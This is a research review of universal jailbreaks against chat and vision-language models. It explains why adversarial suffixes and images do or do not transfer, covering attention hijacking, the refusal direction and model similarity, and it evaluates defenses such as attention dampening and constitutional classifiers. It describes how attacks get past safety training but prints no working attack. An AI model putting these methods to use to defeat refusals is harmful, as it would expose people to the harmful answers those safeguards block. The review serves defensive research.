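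Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models to see whether an image jailbreak, an image that gets a model to ignore its safety training, transfers from one model to another. The chat model Claude 3 Opus scored whether each answer was both harmful and useful to the person asking. An image computed on one model always succeeded on that model, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

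An image computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group. The table shows these results and those for the more closely related models tested next.

| Target model | Transfer from the attacked model or models |
|---|---|
| Outside a group of eight attacked models | None |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Partial: scores rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the attacked model |
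| Same model after two more passes through its data | Slight: about 40%, against 30% without an attack |
| Same starting weights, training in two stages instead of one | None |
| Very similar to eight attacked models | Strong, close to the maximum |

The last row doesn't include the two-stage model, which resisted even the group of eight.

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their result with attacks on image classifiers, which transfer. But most of the evidence for that transfer comes from untargeted attacks, and a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. Targeted universal perturbations, such as the "sea lion" ones, are a fairer comparison, and those also failed to transfer between families of networks. By that comparison, the partial transfer of text suffixes is harder to explain than the failure of the image jailbreaks.

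Fernandez and colleagues' patches transferred between driving systems, but making a system pick one of a few actions is much easier than making a chat model write a whole harmful answer.

### Suffixes as features

As with images, one proposed explanation is that nonsensical triggers carry meaning for the model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that GPT-2 triggers lie close, in the model's internal space, to the text the attacker wanted and to unseen sentences with similar content. The paper suggests that the model treats the trigger as a meaningful passage and continues from it. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) likewise argues that suffixes used to attack chat models contain meaningful features.

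*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much the features activated by different suffixes overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study listed the most active features for each suffix, then compared two lists by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.36 between suffixes computed on different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Two lists of 100 features would share about 53 features at the first value and about 17 at the second.

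The overlap was greater within a family of models than between families, which matches the pattern of transfer in images. But all these suffixes came from searches with similar goals, so some overlap is expected. The figure doesn't show that the shared features make the attack work.

None of these three studies includes a test for suffixes comparable to Park and colleagues' test with relabelled datasets, so the account is based on similarity between activations.

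### Capturing the model's attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) offer a more mechanical account in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They computed each of 1,200 suffixes from a single request to Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and tried every suffix on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

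Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, nearly every successful attack failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on later parts of the text only occasionally made attacks fail. The researchers also copied attention results from successful attacks into failed ones at these few positions, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

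They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes there. In one layer, let Y be the total that attention adds to the last token before the answer, and let Y_T be the part of it that comes from the tokens in T. The dominance of T is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The dominance values of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If Y = (10, 0) and the suffix contributes (9, 3), the suffix's dominance is 90/100 = 0.9, and the dominance values of the other parts add up to 0.1.

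The suffixes reached values at least 1.5 times those of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. A universal perturbation overrides a photograph in a similar way. However, an attack on an image can succeed even if the image's content is lost entirely, whereas a jailbreak succeeds only if the chat model answers the request it received, so the request presumably matters again once the model starts writing.

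Suffixes with stronger capture tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The link also appeared among attacks that had all ended in refusal, so it isn't a by-product of success. An experiment suggests that capture contributes to universality. When the search also rewarded attention to the suffix, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5.

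### The refusal direction

The attention account describes how a suffix influences a model, but not what the suffix changes. Earlier work identified a refusal direction in several chat models, calculated as the average of a model's internal activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

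Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used it to define the push of a suffix. If a is the activation vector for a request alone, a′ the vector with the suffix and r the refusal direction, then

push = a · r − a′ · r

This is nearly the linear classifier from the beginning of the report, with "refuse" and "comply" as the two labels. Suppose a model refuses when a · r is above 2, and three requests score 3, 5 and 9. A suffix with a push of 4 lowers them to −1, 1 and 5, so it succeeds on the first two. The 50% ceiling for one vector and two labels doesn't limit the attack, because the attacker only wants to move inputs from "refuse" to "comply".

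Ball and colleagues computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. Suffixes that worked on other requests tended to have a strong push. Requests that began with a low score along r were easier to jailbreak. Changes at right angles to r also helped, though how much varied by model.

Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less. On Qwen-2.5, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity, measured from the model's activations, roughly doubled the odds that a suffix would transfer from one request to another, but on Vicuna it raised them by only 6%. Similarity alone explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while a statistical model that also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes explained 61 to 79%. Some requests are vulnerable to almost any suffix, and some suffixes work on almost any request. Some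 suffixes even failed on the request they came from and succeeded on others.

The push is an average tendency, and the evidence for it comes from small models of at most 13 billion parameters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) analyzed only one suffix on one model, the one out of 100 that stood out for working on a wide range of requests. The paper reports difficulty finding suffixes that were both universal and transferable.

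### Similar models, similar weaknesses

If suffixes act on internal directions, they should transfer between models that represent text similarly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from three families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts that each model represents most similarly. The more two models' lists overlap, the more similar the models are. Two lists that share 50 prompts contain 150 distinct prompts, so their overlap is 50 out of 150, or one third.

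They then ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts of 33 kinds on every model. For similar models, the strength of an attempt on one predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs. They measured prediction by the chance that a successful attempt ranks above a failed one, which can be high even when few attempts succeed. Many of the 33 kinds, such as role-play, are not fixed suffixes.

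A further experiment supports the view that similarity between models causes transfer. The researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, which made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. This result also supports Zou and colleagues' guess that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Together with the model that Meade and colleagues trained on Llama 2's answers, it suggests that imitation can pass on weaknesses without passing on resistance.

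### Defenses

According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), simple rules can detect nonsensical triggers because they are ungrammatical. These rules don't protect against triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced successful ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* responds by retraining the model on generated triggers, the text counterpart of universal adversarial training.

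*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) describes a defense that uses honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract an attacker's search and reveal the resulting trigger. The defender plants these decoys in the model much as an attacker would plant a backdoor.

Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defense on their explanation. While the model processes a prompt, the defense finds the 1% of contributions from the user's text that receive the most attention and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. It requires no retraining.

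| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The suffixes in this test came from searches on the unprotected models, so the test isn't adaptive. A new search on the protected model might find suffixes that spread their influence over more tokens.

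In the work on sparse autoencoders, passing a model's activations through the autoencoder weakens the gradient and makes the search stall more often. That hinders attackers who rely on gradients, but *FlipJev* (2026) describes an attack that needs no gradients. It targets models that return a decision of a fixed type, such as yes or no, about a document. For each of nine datasets, the search used ten documents to find one suffix. The nine suffixes flipped the model's decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

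### What evaluations count as a universal bypass

Recent studies agree that a universal attack must work on requests outside the search, but they set the bar for success in different places.

| Study | What varies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | 741 requests, one fixed suffix | A classifier scores the answer at least 0.65 out of 1 for harmful usefulness |
| Ball and colleagues | 100 requests, one fixed suffix | A language model judges that the answer complies |
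| Angell and colleagues | 313 requests, 33 kinds of jailbreak | The best of ten answers scores at least 0.5 |
| *FlipJev* | New documents from one dataset | The decision flips |

None of them sets a success rate across requests above which an attack counts as universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the success rate itself as the measure of universality, as Park and colleagues proposed for images.

Counting an attack as successful if any of several answers complies raises the success rate. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers complies is 65%. This measure is sensible for an attacker who can ask repeatedly, but it isn't comparable with a rate from single answers.

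Companies that deploy chat models also ask how much harm an answer could do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes defenses that people spent thousands of hours trying to break with universal jailbreaks. The grader compares each answer with a list of topics that a comprehensive answer would cover, and the answer counts only if it addresses a minimum number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer gives concrete steps. An answer that starts by agreeing and then says nothing useful would fail this test, although it would satisfy the objective that Zou and colleagues optimised.

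The attackers there are people, who can reword their approach for each request. They may therefore reuse a method of asking without repeating any fixed text. Such a bypass is universal in a looser sense than a suffix, and a filter that looks for a recurring string would miss it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with classifiers that judge an exchange as a whole, classifiers that work in two stages, and probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations. Paid attackers, the UK and US government institutes for AI security, and the research organisation FAR.AI tested versions of the system. Even if a suffix stops the model from refusing, the answer still has to pass these separate checks, so an attacker now needs one text or method that defeats several systems at once.
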